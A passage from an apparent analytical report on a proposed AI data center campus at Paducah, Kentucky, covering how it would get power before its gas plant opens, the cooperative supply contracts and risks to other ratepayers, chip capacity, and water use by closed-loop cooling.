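If the campus's power demand rose steadily from zero at the start of 2028 to 1.8 GW at the start of 2032, it would use about 32 terawatt-hours over those four years, more than the gas plant is expected to generate in two years. If demand stayed at 500 MW throughout, roughly what the existing lines might carry, the campus would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours.

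Most of this would probably come from MISO's energy market. Big Rivers Electric Corporation has a recent model for such a deal. Its *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) covers a 482 MW data center that TeraWulf is building at a closed aluminum smelter in Hancock County. Big Rivers will buy energy and capacity in MISO's markets and pass on the cost, and none of its own power plants will serve the data center, according to TeraWulf (2026). The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved the contract on August 21, 2026.

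Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase have also worked together this way before. In February 2026 the state accepted their contract with Block Mining, a bitcoin mining company (Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Filing No. TFS2026-00037* (2026)), and Big Rivers later cited its Block Mining contracts as examples of the same market-based structure. A similar arrangement at Paducah would be quick to set up, but it would not add new supply. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, said in the joint release that the data center would "bring its own power", but under this arrangement it would not do so until 2032.

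The TeraWulf project also gives a rough idea of what the electricity would cost. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies annual purchases of about $233 million, or about $55 per megawatt-hour for 482 MW running around the clock. At the same price, electricity for a 500 MW first phase at Paducah would cost about $240 million a year, and electricity for the full campus about $870 million. Prices could change a lot by 2028. Big Rivers Electric Corporation (2026) told state regulators that it has no duty to buy power in advance to protect TeraWulf from price swings, though TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers to sign contracts with other suppliers.

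Kentucky Power, at the other end of the state, has a similar gap to fill. It plans to have a gas plant running by 2031 for a data center campus near the border of Boyd and Carter counties (Tate, 2026, *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*). In the meantime, it has a two-year agreement to buy capacity from two 71-year-old coal plants in Ohio and Indiana as backup (Tate, 2026, *A Kentucky data center's backstop to meet energy needs?*). Something similar could happen at Paducah. Even without a contract with a particular plant, a new customer that runs day and night draws mostly on plants with spare output, usually gas or coal. A 500 MW campus would add between 1.8 million and 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, depending on the mix.

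NextEra could instead build wind or solar farms. According to Utility Dive, Ketchum has described serving data centers first with renewables and storage, which are quick to build, and adding gas later. The Paducah plan includes storage and gas but no renewables. Matching the annual energy use of a 500 MW campus would take about 2 GW of solar panels and well over 10,000 acres. The fact sheet allows for "additional advanced energy technologies in the future", which is too vague to count as a plan for 2028.

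The state may press the partners for a better answer. An order Governor Andy Beshear issued in August 2026 requires data center developers to file an energy plan showing that they can meet their needs without raising other customers' rates, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties. TeraWulf, which submitted its plan just over a week later, describes the order as covering both near-term and long-term needs, so a plan for Paducah would have to deal with the years before 2032.

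### Whether MISO would have enough capacity

In MISO's auction for summer 2025, the capacity price rose to $666.50 per megawatt-day, from $30 the summer before. The price averaged about $217 over the year in the northern and central part of the region, which includes Kentucky. At that price, capacity for the full campus would cost about $154 million a year, far less than the campus would spend on energy.

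MISO's old pricing formula kept the price low until there was a shortage, but it had just adopted one that raises the price gradually as the surplus shrinks, so the jump didn't mean that the region had run out of capacity. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argued in a court brief that MISO's reserves for 2025–26 exceeded expected peak demand plus a margin of safety.

The spring 2026 auction was more reassuring. MISO declared that the region had ample resources for the coming year, according to *Upbeat grid outlook for central US undercuts Trump rationale* (Tomich, 2026). The auction cleared 4.8 GW more capacity than the year before, Modo Energy reported. It also cleared a record 9.1 GW of demand resources for the summer, according to Energy Central. Demand resources are mostly customers who agree to use less power when the grid is short.

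But the 2026 results are weak evidence about 2030, because an auction covers only one year ahead. At full size, the campus would need capacity equal to about 40% of the 2026 increase, and it would be one of many new data centers. In May, MISO (2026) told federal regulators that load growth projections were "unlike what has been seen in the last few decades".

The Paducah schedule is awkward for the Department of Energy, which has ordered coal plants in the Midwest to stay open past their owners' planned closing dates because, it says, the region faces a reliability emergency. If it is right, connecting a very large new customer to the same regional grid four years before its power plant is ready would make it worse. MISO's more optimistic forecast makes the schedule easier to defend but weakens the department's case for keeping the coal plants open.

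### Connecting the batteries by 2028

A developer can build a large battery in a year or two, so the grid connection is the harder part of starting in 2028. As with the gas plant, MISO's standard process would probably not produce an agreement before 2030, unless NextEra has an older request in the queue that it could use.

MISO's fast track suits the batteries better than the gas plant, because a battery can easily start within the required three years. A project must normally be in the same zone of MISO's grid as the customers who need it, and the capacity requested can't exceed 150% of the need. The limit for a 1.8 GW campus would be 2.7 GW. The batteries would fit just under that limit, but the batteries and the gas plant together, at 4.6 GW, would exceed it if MISO counted both against the same need. NextEra's 155 MW Tradewater battery is only 6% of the planned battery capacity, and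 the company hasn't linked it to Paducah.

The lines also limit how fast the batteries can charge and discharge. If the lines could carry 500 MW and the first phase of the campus used 300, the remaining 200 MW would again take 61 hours to fill the full set of four-hour batteries. During discharge, the campus could use 300 MW and the lines could carry away 500, so more than two thirds of the batteries' 2.6 GW capacity would be unusable. Later, if the batteries charged at full speed while the campus ran at its maximum, the two would draw 4.4 GW, far more than the old enrichment plant ever used.

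NextEra could avoid some of this by putting batteries elsewhere on the regional grid, though they would then do less to smooth swings in the campus's power demand. It could also connect fewer batteries behind the campus's own meter and never export power, which might require less study. NextEra could plausibly install the first few hundred megawatts in 2028, but not 2.6 GW by then.

### Running the campus on interruptible power

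A large customer can often connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short. Firm service requires a grid that can supply the customer's full load even at the yearly peak. If the customer takes non-firm service instead, the operator can reduce the customer's load during peak hours, so the customer may not have to wait for every new line or power plant.

MISO hasn't finished its rules for this. On June 18, 2026, in a case about large loads, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered MISO to justify its current rules or propose new ones. A work schedule from OMS (2026), the organization of state regulators in MISO's region, lists the dates for non-firm service and a later step up to firm service as to be determined. Brookfield therefore can't yet know the exact terms it would be agreeing to.

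Big Rivers' contracts already allow some flexibility. TeraWulf must cut its load before households and other firm-service customers do during a local voltage problem or when MISO declares the most serious level of energy emergency. TeraWulf may also join MISO's demand response programs, in which customers promise to reduce their use when MISO calls on them. A paper mill that Big Rivers supplies sought to join one such program for 2026–27, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Joint Special Contract Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026).

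Batteries would make such terms much easier for a data center to accept. Suppose MISO told Big Rivers to shed load on a January morning when the campus was using 500 MW. The batteries could start discharging within seconds and supply 400 MW, cutting the campus's draw from the grid to 100 MW while the computers kept running. Doing that for four hours would take 1.6 GWh, less than a sixth of what the full four-hour batteries could deliver. NextEra couldn't also sell that 400 MW to MISO as capacity, because that would count it twice.

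A long cold spell would be hardest on the batteries, because winter emergencies can last for days and the batteries would have to recharge at night from a grid that was still short of power. After the first day or so, Brookfield might have to shut down some of its computers. It could pause training and restart it later from a saved copy, but customers using the AI models would notice the interruption.

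## Selling power to the campus and protecting other customers

Brookfield would buy the campus's electricity from Jackson Purchase, the local cooperative, under a contract that the Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC) must approve. No contract is public. The best guide to its likely terms is the agreement the PSC approved in August 2026 for TeraWulf's 482 MW data center in Hancock County, which Big Rivers will supply through another of its member cooperatives, Kenergy. Similar terms would make Brookfield pay nearly all the costs that Big Rivers can trace to the campus. They wouldn't protect anyone from higher market prices, and they would be far too weak if Big Rivers also committed to buying NextEra's output for decades.

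### Who would sell to whom

The plan probably involves three sales. NextEra would sell power to Big Rivers, Big Rivers would sell it to Jackson Purchase, and Jackson Purchase would sell it to Brookfield. The joint release describes only the last two. The right-hand column of the table is inferred mainly from the TeraWulf agreement.

| Contract | What the partners have disclosed | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
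| NextEra and Big Rivers | NextEra would own the gas plant and batteries | A long-term purchase contract, or separate dealings with MISO's market |
| Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase | Big Rivers would supply wholesale power | Their existing wholesale contract, with special terms for the campus |
| Jackson Purchase and Brookfield | Jackson Purchase would supply retail power, with PSC approval | One agreement that Big Rivers also signs |
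| NextEra and Brookfield | Nothing | Possibly a direct promise by Brookfield to help pay for the plant |

NextEra could sell the gas plant's output into MISO's market while Big Rivers bought the campus's power from the same market. The plant would then be "dedicated" to the campus in name only. A long-term contract is more likely, because spending $6 billion or more on the plant without a committed buyer would be a large risk for NextEra.

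The TeraWulf agreement already allows for such a contract. TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers for an alternative to MISO's market. According to Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information* (2026), the cooperative must then make reasonable efforts to buy from other suppliers, and TeraWulf bears all the costs and risks. At Paducah, NextEra could be the other supplier.

A company that sells electricity to the public can become a regulated utility, so NextEra has good reason not to sell directly to Brookfield. Selling through the cooperatives avoids most of that problem. But because the site lies outside any utility's certified territory, the PSC may also have to decide whether Jackson Purchase has the right to serve it.

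The cooperatives would keep only a small part of what Brookfield paid. In the TeraWulf deal, Big Rivers passes on the market price without a markup and charges a separate fee, which it expects to bring in more than $15 million a year. Kenergy expects its own fee to bring in more than $1 million a year. If the data center runs around the clock, the two fees come to about $3.80 per megawatt-hour, on top of roughly $2.40 for transmission. Most of the rest goes to whoever generated the power.

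### A customer bigger than its supplier

Big Rivers has 1,114 MW available, including 936 MW that the cooperative owns. The campus would need about 1.6 times the available total. With TeraWulf's data center, the load from the two customers would reach 2,282 MW, more than twice what Big Rivers has available.

The mismatch is even greater at Jackson Purchase. If each of its 23,000 customers used 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month, a typical amount for a home in the region, their average demand would be about 38 MW. Some are businesses that use much more than a home, but the campus would still use far more power than all 23,000 customers combined.

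The campus's power would come from NextEra and the market, so Big Rivers wouldn't have to triple its fleet of power plants. But Big Rivers would have to pay MISO for whatever it bought on the market, even if Brookfield didn't pay Big Rivers. At the roughly $55 per megawatt-hour implied by TeraWulf's tax estimate, power for the full campus would cost about $72 million a month. Two unpaid months would come to about $1,200 for each of the 120,000 customers that Big Rivers' member cooperatives serve.

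### Unpaid bills

Big Rivers Electric Corporation protects itself against nonpayment mainly by holding collateral. TeraWulf must provide security worth twice its highest estimated monthly bill. It must also prepay or provide security for a full year of capacity, because Big Rivers commits to buying capacity a year at a time. The table applies the main terms to the campus, assuming average prices of $55 per megawatt-hour for electricity and $217 per megawatt-day for capacity, and scaling the fees in proportion to demand.

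| Term | TeraWulf, 482 MW | Campus, 1,800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral for monthly bills | about $39 million | about $145 million |
| Capacity, prepaid or secured | about $41 million | about $154 million |
| Minimum demand for the first six years | 482 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Big Rivers' annual fee | more than $15 million | about $56 million |
| Annual transmission payment | more than $10 million | about $37 million |

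The actual collateral would be higher, because Big Rivers bases it on the most expensive month rather than an average one. The fee might be lower, since Brookfield could ask for a discount on such a large purchase.

In a cold snap, the campus's debt could quickly exceed even two months' collateral. Each month's bill is due on the 20th of the next month, so by then the campus would owe for about 50 days of power, or $119 million at average prices. A day at $500 per megawatt-hour would cost another $21.6 million, and after two such days the debt would be larger than the collateral.

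The TeraWulf agreement deals with this through emergency billing. Once TeraWulf's debt exceeds its collateral, Big Rivers can bill it every day, and TeraWulf must pay by the next business day even if it disputes the amount. If it doesn't, Kenergy can cut off the power without further notice. This protection is strong if the cooperatives are willing to disconnect a data center during a winter storm.

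In a data request about this part of the agreement, staff of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) asked what TeraWulf would have owed for January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern pushed up prices. They also asked why Big Rivers would recalculate the collateral only at set intervals, rather than whenever prices rose sharply. Staff would have even more reason to ask these questions about Paducah, where the same price spike would cost almost four times as much.

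### A customer that leaves or never arrives

A data center may close early, use much less power than planned, or never open. If its owner then doesn't pay for the lines and substations built to serve it, the utility will try to recover the cost from its other customers.

Big Rivers' customers have faced this problem before. Two aluminum smelters owned by Century once bought much of the utility's power, and they left costs behind when they exited the system. The PSC let Big Rivers record these costs as regulatory assets, meaning it could collect them from customers later. More than a decade after the smelters' supply arrangements changed, Big Rivers is still paying down the balance and plans to put part of its income from TeraWulf toward it.

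The main protection in the TeraWulf agreement is a minimum payment. The contract lasts 15 years, and for the first six, TeraWulf must pay charges based on its full 482 MW even if it uses less. After that, its demand can fall, but Big Rivers' fee per kilowatt rises as demand falls. Big Rivers lists no separate exit fee among the protections in its cover letter to the PSC.

TeraWulf must also deposit the estimated cost of any new equipment before Big Rivers builds it. When the work ends, or if the agreement ends first, they settle any difference between the deposit and the actual cost. Such a deposit would be the most useful protection against a campus that never opened, because Big Rivers would already hold the money.

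A long-term contract with NextEra would be much riskier for Big Rivers than the TeraWulf deal, in which it adds no power plants to its books and by default buys capacity only one year ahead. If Big Rivers agreed to pay for a $7 billion gas plant over 20 years at an 8% return, it would owe about $713 million a year before fuel. If Brookfield's minimum lasted only six years and Brookfield then left, Big Rivers would still owe about $10 billion over the remaining 14 years, or about $83,000 for each of its members' customers. Big Rivers could resell the power, perhaps at a good price, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

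Big Rivers could avoid most of this risk by making Brookfield's minimum payments last as long as its own payments to NextEra. It would be better protected if it agreed to pay NextEra only what Brookfield paid, because NextEra's shareholders would then bear the loss. An exit fee would also help if it covered the remaining payments minus the resale value of the power.

It also matters which company signs the contract. TeraWulf's contract is with a subsidiary called Justified DataPower LLC, and Brookfield may well set up a similar company for Paducah. A promise from a company whose only asset is a half-empty data center would be worth little, so the cooperatives should insist on a guarantee from the parent company or a bank.

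### The cost of new power lines

The simplest way to keep grid costs off other customers' bills is direct assignment, in which the customer who needs a new line pays for it. The deposit in the TeraWulf agreement works this way. TeraWulf also pays Big Rivers' standard transmission rate for 482 MW, which helps cover the cost of the existing network.

This arrangement suits Hancock County better than Paducah. Five 161-kilovolt circuits with 482 MW of capacity already run to the old smelter there, and they have carried little power since it closed in 2022. Selling that unused capacity benefits other customers at almost no cost to them. At Paducah, the lines could carry only a fraction of the campus's full load, and some of them belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority, so much of Brookfield's payments would have to pay for new construction.

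The cost of regional transmission lines is harder to assign. When MISO approves a large line that helps many utilities, it spreads the cost across all of them. The campus would pay a share because it would use so much electricity, but every other customer would also pay, even if the line were needed mostly for new data centers. In *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*, Niemeyer (2026) reports that an attorney with an environmental legal group raised this concern about TeraWulf's project. A contract between Big Rivers and Brookfield could not fully solve the problem because MISO's rules are under federal control.

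### Higher market prices

A large new customer can also raise the price of electricity for everyone who buys from the same market. MISO uses the cheapest plants first, so extra demand means it must also use more expensive ones, and the last plant it needs sets the price for everyone. Capacity prices are set in a similar way.

TeraWulf pays the market price for its own power, however high that gets, but it doesn't compensate a household in Indiana whose utility pays more because TeraWulf's demand has raised the price. An increase of $1 per megawatt-hour would add about $14 a year to the bill of a home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a month, if its utility bought all its power on the market and passed on the full increase.

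Big Rivers' customers would suffer less from a higher price than many others, because the cooperative has power plants to sell from and its income would rise along with its costs. Utilities that own too little capacity lack this protection. PSC staff asked whether TeraWulf's 482 MW would be enough to affect capacity costs in Big Rivers' part of the MISO region. That question will be more pressing for the Paducah campus, which would be nearly four times as large.

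Other customers' main protection is new supply, so the gas plant's opening date matters to them. Until it opens, the campus would depend largely on the existing market. After that, the plant could offset most of the campus's upward pressure on prices, provided it is big enough and runs when needed.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The partners' answer to all these worries is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generation that their data centers need and to pay its full cost. They also promised to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, to negotiate separate electricity rates, and to pay for the power and equipment reserved for them whether they use it or not. The other commitments concern local hiring and making backup generators available when the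 grid is short of power.

Neither Brookfield nor NextEra was among those seven companies, though one of them could become a tenant at Paducah. In the joint release, NextEra and its partners describe the project as "fulfilling" the pledge, while Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, more modestly calls it "in line with" the pledge.

The pledge is voluntary and has no penalties, and no agency is responsible for checking whether companies keep it. States, rather than the federal government, regulate retail electricity prices. If Brookfield broke the pledge, a Jackson Purchase customer couldn't use it to get money back.

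The promises could still do some good if somebody wrote them into a binding contract. The PSC could require the relevant terms before approving the supply agreement. The Department of Energy could put them in the lease, which would let the department act against Brookfield as its landlord. The department hasn't announced any plan to do so.

### What the PSC has to decide

Kentucky law requires a utility's rates to be "fair, just and reasonable" and its service to be adequate, efficient and reasonable. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC)'s *Order* (2026) opening the TeraWulf case applied this standard to the whole agreement. The law doesn't specifically require proof that other customers will pay nothing extra. The PSC can also weigh benefits such as jobs and tax revenue, as it did for TeraWulf.

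Big Rivers filed the TeraWulf agreement on April 14, 2026, and asked for it to take effect a month later. The PSC suspended it for up to five months to investigate. Kenergy, TeraWulf and the state attorney general joined the case. The attorney general's office, which represents consumers, questioned Big Rivers in writing. There was a public comment meeting but no hearing with witnesses, because the parties asked the PSC to decide on the written record. The PSC approved the agreement on August 21.

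According to Niemeyer, the Kentucky Public Service Commission found that the agreement gave ratepayers "adequate protections" and allocated the financial risks appropriately. The commissioners also pointed to its safeguards in case the data center used much less electricity than expected. They required commission approval before any amendment takes effect, so Big Rivers can't later relax TeraWulf's terms on its own.

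The Paducah agreement would probably follow a similar path, with more dispute over the details. The PSC would judge a much larger load, new transmission lines, and perhaps a purchase contract with NextEra. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale prices that companies like NextEra charge, but the PSC could still examine whether Big Rivers was wise to sign the contract. For power to flow at the start of 2028, the cooperatives should file by about the middle of 2027. Staff asked TeraWulf for the energy plan that the governor's August order requires, according to TeraWulf (2026), so Brookfield should expect the same request.

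No filing for the campus has been found. The list of open cases in Big Rivers' *Regulatory Affairs & Compliance* had entries up to the end of July 2026, and none was for the campus.

### Negotiated contracts and standard rules

Big Rivers has a standard wholesale rate for new and expanding industrial customers, the Large Industrial Customer Expansion tariff, which it applies to TeraWulf. But TeraWulf's agreement prevails where the two conflict. The important protections are therefore the ones Big Rivers negotiates with each customer.

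Other Kentucky utilities have moved toward fixed rules for data centers. In October 2025, the PSC approved a data center tariff for EKPC, a cooperative serving other parts of the state (EKPC, 2025). Louisville Gas & Electric and Kentucky Utilities proposed that data centers of at least 100 MW pay for at least 80% of the electricity they say they need, according to WUOT. The PSC declined to approve that tariff alongside the utilities' new gas plants and left it for a separate rate case, WKMS (2025) reported.

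A negotiated contract can fit an unusual project like Paducah better than a standard tariff can, but its terms depend on how well a small cooperative bargains with a firm that manages more than $1 trillion. The public also sees less of a negotiated contract than of a tariff. Big Rivers blacked out its fees in the published TeraWulf agreement, although it later disclosed roughly how much they would bring in. The attorney general's office got the full text only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

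### Whether other customers would pay "not a dollar"

NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, promised in the joint release that the project would put "not a dollar of added cost on an existing customer's electric bill." The partners' documents are more cautious elsewhere. Elsewhere in the release, they refer only to residential and small-business customers, leaving out the factories and mills that Big Rivers also serves. In its question sheet, the Paducah American Energy Hub answers "No" when asked if the project will affect local rates, but then says that the cooperatives' pricing "helps protect" households and small businesses.

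Big Rivers made a claim about TeraWulf much like Ketchum's. Its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) puts the marginal cost of serving the data center at $0 because TeraWulf pays for everything. The agreement also has a catch-all clause that bars the cooperatives from subsidizing TeraWulf "directly or indirectly," which should help Big Rivers win a dispute over a charge the agreement left out. But the $0 figure includes only the costs TeraWulf causes Big Rivers, so it ignores any effect on market prices.

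Other customers could benefit. Once Big Rivers' earnings pass a set level, 60% of the excess goes toward the old regulatory assets and 40% returns to customers as bill credits. If the whole $15 million fee from TeraWulf counted as excess, the credits would total $6 million a year, or about $50 per customer on average. A larger fee from Paducah could bring larger credits.

The best reason for doubt is what happened with another of Big Rivers' large customers, the steelmaker Nucor. Other customers paid millions of dollars in electricity costs connected with Nucor's mill, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. They paid through the fuel charge, which adjusts bills when fuel and purchased power become more expensive. Big Rivers had left its sales to Nucor out of the calculation, so other customers covered costs of serving the mill.

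The PSC ordered Big Rivers to include those sales. It also ruled that Big Rivers could seek to recover reasonable costs of serving Nucor through a separate line on customers' bills, which the cooperative proposed in June 2026. Customers may therefore keep paying, though they would see the charge. Big Rivers' chief executive, Don Gulley, defended the Nucor deal as "a win."

Byron Gary of the Kentucky Resources Council, commenting on the Nucor case, warned that special contracts with data centers could let such costs be "socialized over to the bills of all the other ratepayers." He was speaking about data centers in general and before anyone outside the negotiations had seen terms for Paducah. The TeraWulf agreement is much better designed to protect other customers than the Nucor arrangement, because it assigns the data center's power costs directly to the data center. But the Nucor costs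 reached other customers through a billing formula that few of them would have read, and the Paducah contracts will be more complicated.

Ketchum's promise is therefore plausible for costs billed directly to Brookfield, but it is nearly impossible to guarantee for the cost of regional power lines and for market prices. Nobody could prove afterward that the campus had added nothing to either.

### How Kentucky Power is doing it

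The main alternative is for the utility to build the power plant itself, as Kentucky Power plans to do for its data center customer, also TeraWulf. On November 13, 2026, Kentucky Power asked the PSC to approve the gas plant and the grid connections (Tate, *Kentucky Power files PSC request for infrastructure*, 2026). The plant would have a capacity of 760 MW, compared with 1 GW for the planned campus (Marcellus Drilling News, *Data Center Pulls M-U Gas to New 760 MW Plant*, 2026). *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant* (The Louisville Focal, 2026) puts the cost at $2.81 billion and reports worries about household bills in one of Kentucky's poorest regions.

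That is about $3,700 per kilowatt. At that price, NextEra's 2 GW plant would cost $7.4 billion, near the top of the range suggested by similar projects.

Kentucky Power's customers are at risk because a regulated utility that builds an approved plant can normally charge them for its cost plus a return. The utility has only about 160,000 customers, so if TeraWulf left and nobody else wanted the power, the plant's cost would come to more than $17,000 per customer. To guard against this, the PSC has approved special terms for Kentucky Power customers that use 150 MW or more, according to Appalachian Power's *Data Centers*. These terms should shield all other customers from financial risk.

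Large customers can also help pay for things a utility already owns. Attorney General Russell Coleman's office argued in a filing that TeraWulf could help offset the cost of a cooling tower at a West Virginia coal plant that Kentucky Power partly owns (Tate, 2026, *Data center could help lower cost of Kentucky Power cooling tower project*). The Paducah campus would help less in this way if none of Big Rivers' own plants served it, as with TeraWulf in Hancock County.

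On paper, the Paducah plan is safer for ordinary customers than Kentucky Power's, because NextEra's investors would own the gas plant and bear the risk of building it. But Kentucky Power's plan gets closer public scrutiny, since the PSC has to decide whether the plant is needed before the utility can charge customers for it. If Big Rivers signed a 20-year contract for NextEra's output without matching commitments from Brookfield, Big Rivers' customers would face much the same risk as Kentucky Power's, for a plant more than twice the size.

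## The data center, its computing power and its water use

How much electricity Brookfield would buy depends on what it puts in its buildings, and it has published very little about that. Up to 1.8 GW of utility capacity would support over 1.2 GW of compute capacity, enough for roughly 375,000 to 570,000 of today's leading AI chips. No tenant has been publicly named. The partners say the data center and the gas plant together would use less than 5 million gallons of water a day. That figure is plausible for the data center, but a 2 GW gas plant with ordinary cooling towers would alone use more.

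### From 1.8 GW to 1.2 GW

Data center operators measure energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole site uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to the computing equipment. Large new AI data centers usually have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3, and Google reports about 1.09 across its data centers. The industry average, which includes many older and smaller sites, is about 1.5.

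Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 also gives 1.5, but the campus's PUE is probably lower. The 1.8 GW is a maximum and the 1.2 GW is a minimum, so 1.5 is the highest ratio the announcement allows. Brookfield also has a strong financial reason to do better than 1.5. At TeraWulf's estimated price of about $55 per megawatt-hour, the 0.6 GW of overhead would cost about $290 million a year, compared with about $115 million at a PUE of 1.2.

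Utility capacity has to cover the hour of the year when cooling is hardest. The table estimates how the campus might use its power on a very hot afternoon. The estimate assumes that 6% of the power for computing is lost in transformers and backup power equipment, and that the cooling system needs one unit of electricity to remove four units of heat.

| Use | Power |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 1,200 MW |
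| Electrical losses | 72 MW |
| Lighting, offices and other equipment | 20 MW |
| Cooling | 323 MW |
| Left over | 185 MW |

Even with these cautious assumptions, 185 MW remains. Brookfield may want it as a reserve, or to recharge batteries inside the buildings. The companies said "over" 1.2 GW, so Brookfield may also plan to install more computers than that. An AI company that rents the site would probably want to use any spare capacity for more chips.

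### How many chips 1.2 GW could run

AI data centers do most of their computing on accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations at once. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells them in racks of 72, along with ordinary processors and internal networking. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator. Adding 10% for storage and the network between racks brings that to about 2.1 kilowatts, so 1.2 GW could run about 570,000 accelerators in nearly 8,000 racks.

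Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks draw roughly 210 kilowatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator with the same 10% added. The campus could run about 375,000 of these accelerators, fewer than with the older chips because each uses more power. But each also does much more work, so the campus would have more computing power in total. Chips installed in 2032 will probably use more power still.

The first phase would be much smaller. If the existing lines could deliver 500 MW and the same 1.5 ratio applied, about 333 MW would reach the computers, enough to run roughly 100,000 to 160,000 accelerators.

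At full size, Paducah would be among the largest AI sites planned so far, but not the largest. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners were building a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon was building one of about 2.2 GW in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. Both were partly running by the end of that year. Meta was planning more than 2 GW in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with room to expand to 5 GW. These figures are for whole sites, so they should be compared with Paducah's 1.8 GW. By 2032, a campus of that size may no longer be unusually large.

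### The missing tenant

The partners expect the campus to serve leading AI companies, but no document published by early December 2026 names one. The U.S. Department of Energy calls it a campus for AI and high-performance computing, which could include scientific simulations, but the department hasn't said that the government would use the campus.

Brookfield may already be talking privately to a tenant. Technology companies often keep their names out of early plans. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Data centers need massive power* that local planners in Mason County, Kentucky, approved rezoning more than 2,000 acres for an undisclosed company's data center. But some proposals have no customer behind them. Colby Kirk, who recruits employers for eastern Kentucky, told Niemeyer that it is hard to tell real data center inquiries from speculative ones.

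TeraWulf's 482 MW project in Hancock County is further along in securing a tenant, because Anthropic is leasing it. A long lease with a company that can pay gives lenders a reason to finance the buildings. Without one, Brookfield would have to use more of its own money or pay more to borrow.

An empty data center would also be expensive to keep. If Brookfield accepted minimum payments like TeraWulf's, scaled up to 1.8 GW, it would owe about $93 million a year in supplier fees and transmission charges for the first six years, however little power it used. Brookfield could hold empty buildings until it found a tenant, but chips lose value quickly as better ones come out. It expects about 70% of the $100 billion to go toward equipment such as servers and chips, so its potential loss depends heavily on whether it or the tenant would buy that equipment.

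Brookfield could best limit its losses by building in stages and starting each one only after a tenant has signed, but the campus might then never reach its full 1.8 GW. The tenant's choice of chips would also affect the design, including how much heat each rack gives off and how warm its cooling water can be. Brookfield probably needs to settle those details in 2027 for the first buildings to open in 2028.

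### How closed-loop cooling works

In a modern AI rack, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries away most of their heat. A heat exchanger transfers that heat to a second loop of water, which carries it outside. Fans and air conditioning remove the rest of the heat.

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it releases heat outdoors. In evaporative cooling, warm water trickles through a tower while air blows past it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying away heat and leaving salts behind, so operators regularly drain some of the remaining water and replace it.

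In a fully closed system, the water stays inside pipes. Fans blow air over the pipes, much as in a car radiator, and chillers provide extra cooling when the outdoor air is too warm. The system needs water for the initial fill and small amounts later to replace what it loses through leaks and maintenance.

In its question sheet, the Paducah American Energy Hub says that the cooling system "continuously recirculates the same water", but recirculation alone doesn't prevent large losses. The old uranium plant recirculated about 500 million gallons a day and still lost 12 million to 25 million to evaporation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Paducah Site Tour* (2012). An operator can also connect a sealed loop around the chips to an evaporative tower outside. However, the partners contrast the campus's design with evaporative cooling in the question sheet and promise only small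 top-ups, so they evidently mean a system that is closed throughout.

The water savings would be large. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. At full load, the campus would have to get rid of about 1.3 GW of heat, and doing so by evaporation would use roughly 12 million gallons a day. The old plant took in about 12 million gallons a day when running at 900 MW, or 13,300 gallons per megawatt, including the water it drained. At that rate, the campus would need about 17 million gallons a day.

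The fans and chillers that save this water use more electricity than an evaporative tower, especially in a humid Kentucky summer. If closed cooling added an average of 5% to 10% to the computing power over a year, it would use another 60 to 120 MW and cost about $29 million to $58 million. Generating that power would use some water too, but less than a million gallons a day even at a gas plant with cooling towers, so closed cooling would still leave more water in the river.

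Neighbors may dislike the noise from a closed cooling system. According to the question sheet, cooling equipment is the main source of noise at a data center, and a closed system needs many fans. Chips that tolerate warmer water would reduce the noise, because the chillers could stay off for more of the year.

### What the old plant really used

In its fact sheet, the Paducah American Energy Hub calls the partners' 5 million gallons a day "less than 20% of the plant's historic use". The partners compare it with the 30 million gallons a day the old plant was designed to use, but the claim is also correct for actual average use. The department's 2012 tour document gives that average as 26 million gallons a day, with peaks of 30 million to 32 million, so 5 million is 19% of the average.

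The plant used less water when it ran at lower power. The figure of 26 million gallons a day fits its normal load of 1,600 to 1,700 MW, but in the summer of 2012 it ran at only 900 MW and needed about 12 million gallons a day for cooling. The project's limit is about 42% of the 2012 amount and five times what the site needed in 2023, which was about 1 million gallons a day according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Water Pump Project Improves Efficiency, Sustainability at Paducah Site* (2023).

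The local development agency, Greater Paducah Economic Development, wrongly announced that the project would use "20% less water" than the old plant was designed to use. A 20% reduction would mean using 24 million gallons a day, but the same announcement later gives the correct limit of 5 million.

In all these comparisons, water "use" could mean withdrawal or consumption, and the partners haven't specified which. Withdrawal is the water a plant takes from the river, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Both are small for a data center with closed-loop cooling, but at a gas plant they can differ by a factor of 100.

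### The gas plant's share

A combined-cycle gas plant uses water mainly to turn steam from its second turbine back into liquid. The table shows typical figures for a 2 GW plant at full output, which would generate 48,000 megawatt-hours a day.

| Cooling method | Withdrawn per day | Consumed per day |
|---|---|---|
| River water passed through once and returned warm | about 530 million gallons | about 5 million gallons |
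| Cooling towers | about 12 million gallons | about 10 million gallons |
| Air-cooled condenser | under 0.5 million gallons | under 0.5 million gallons |

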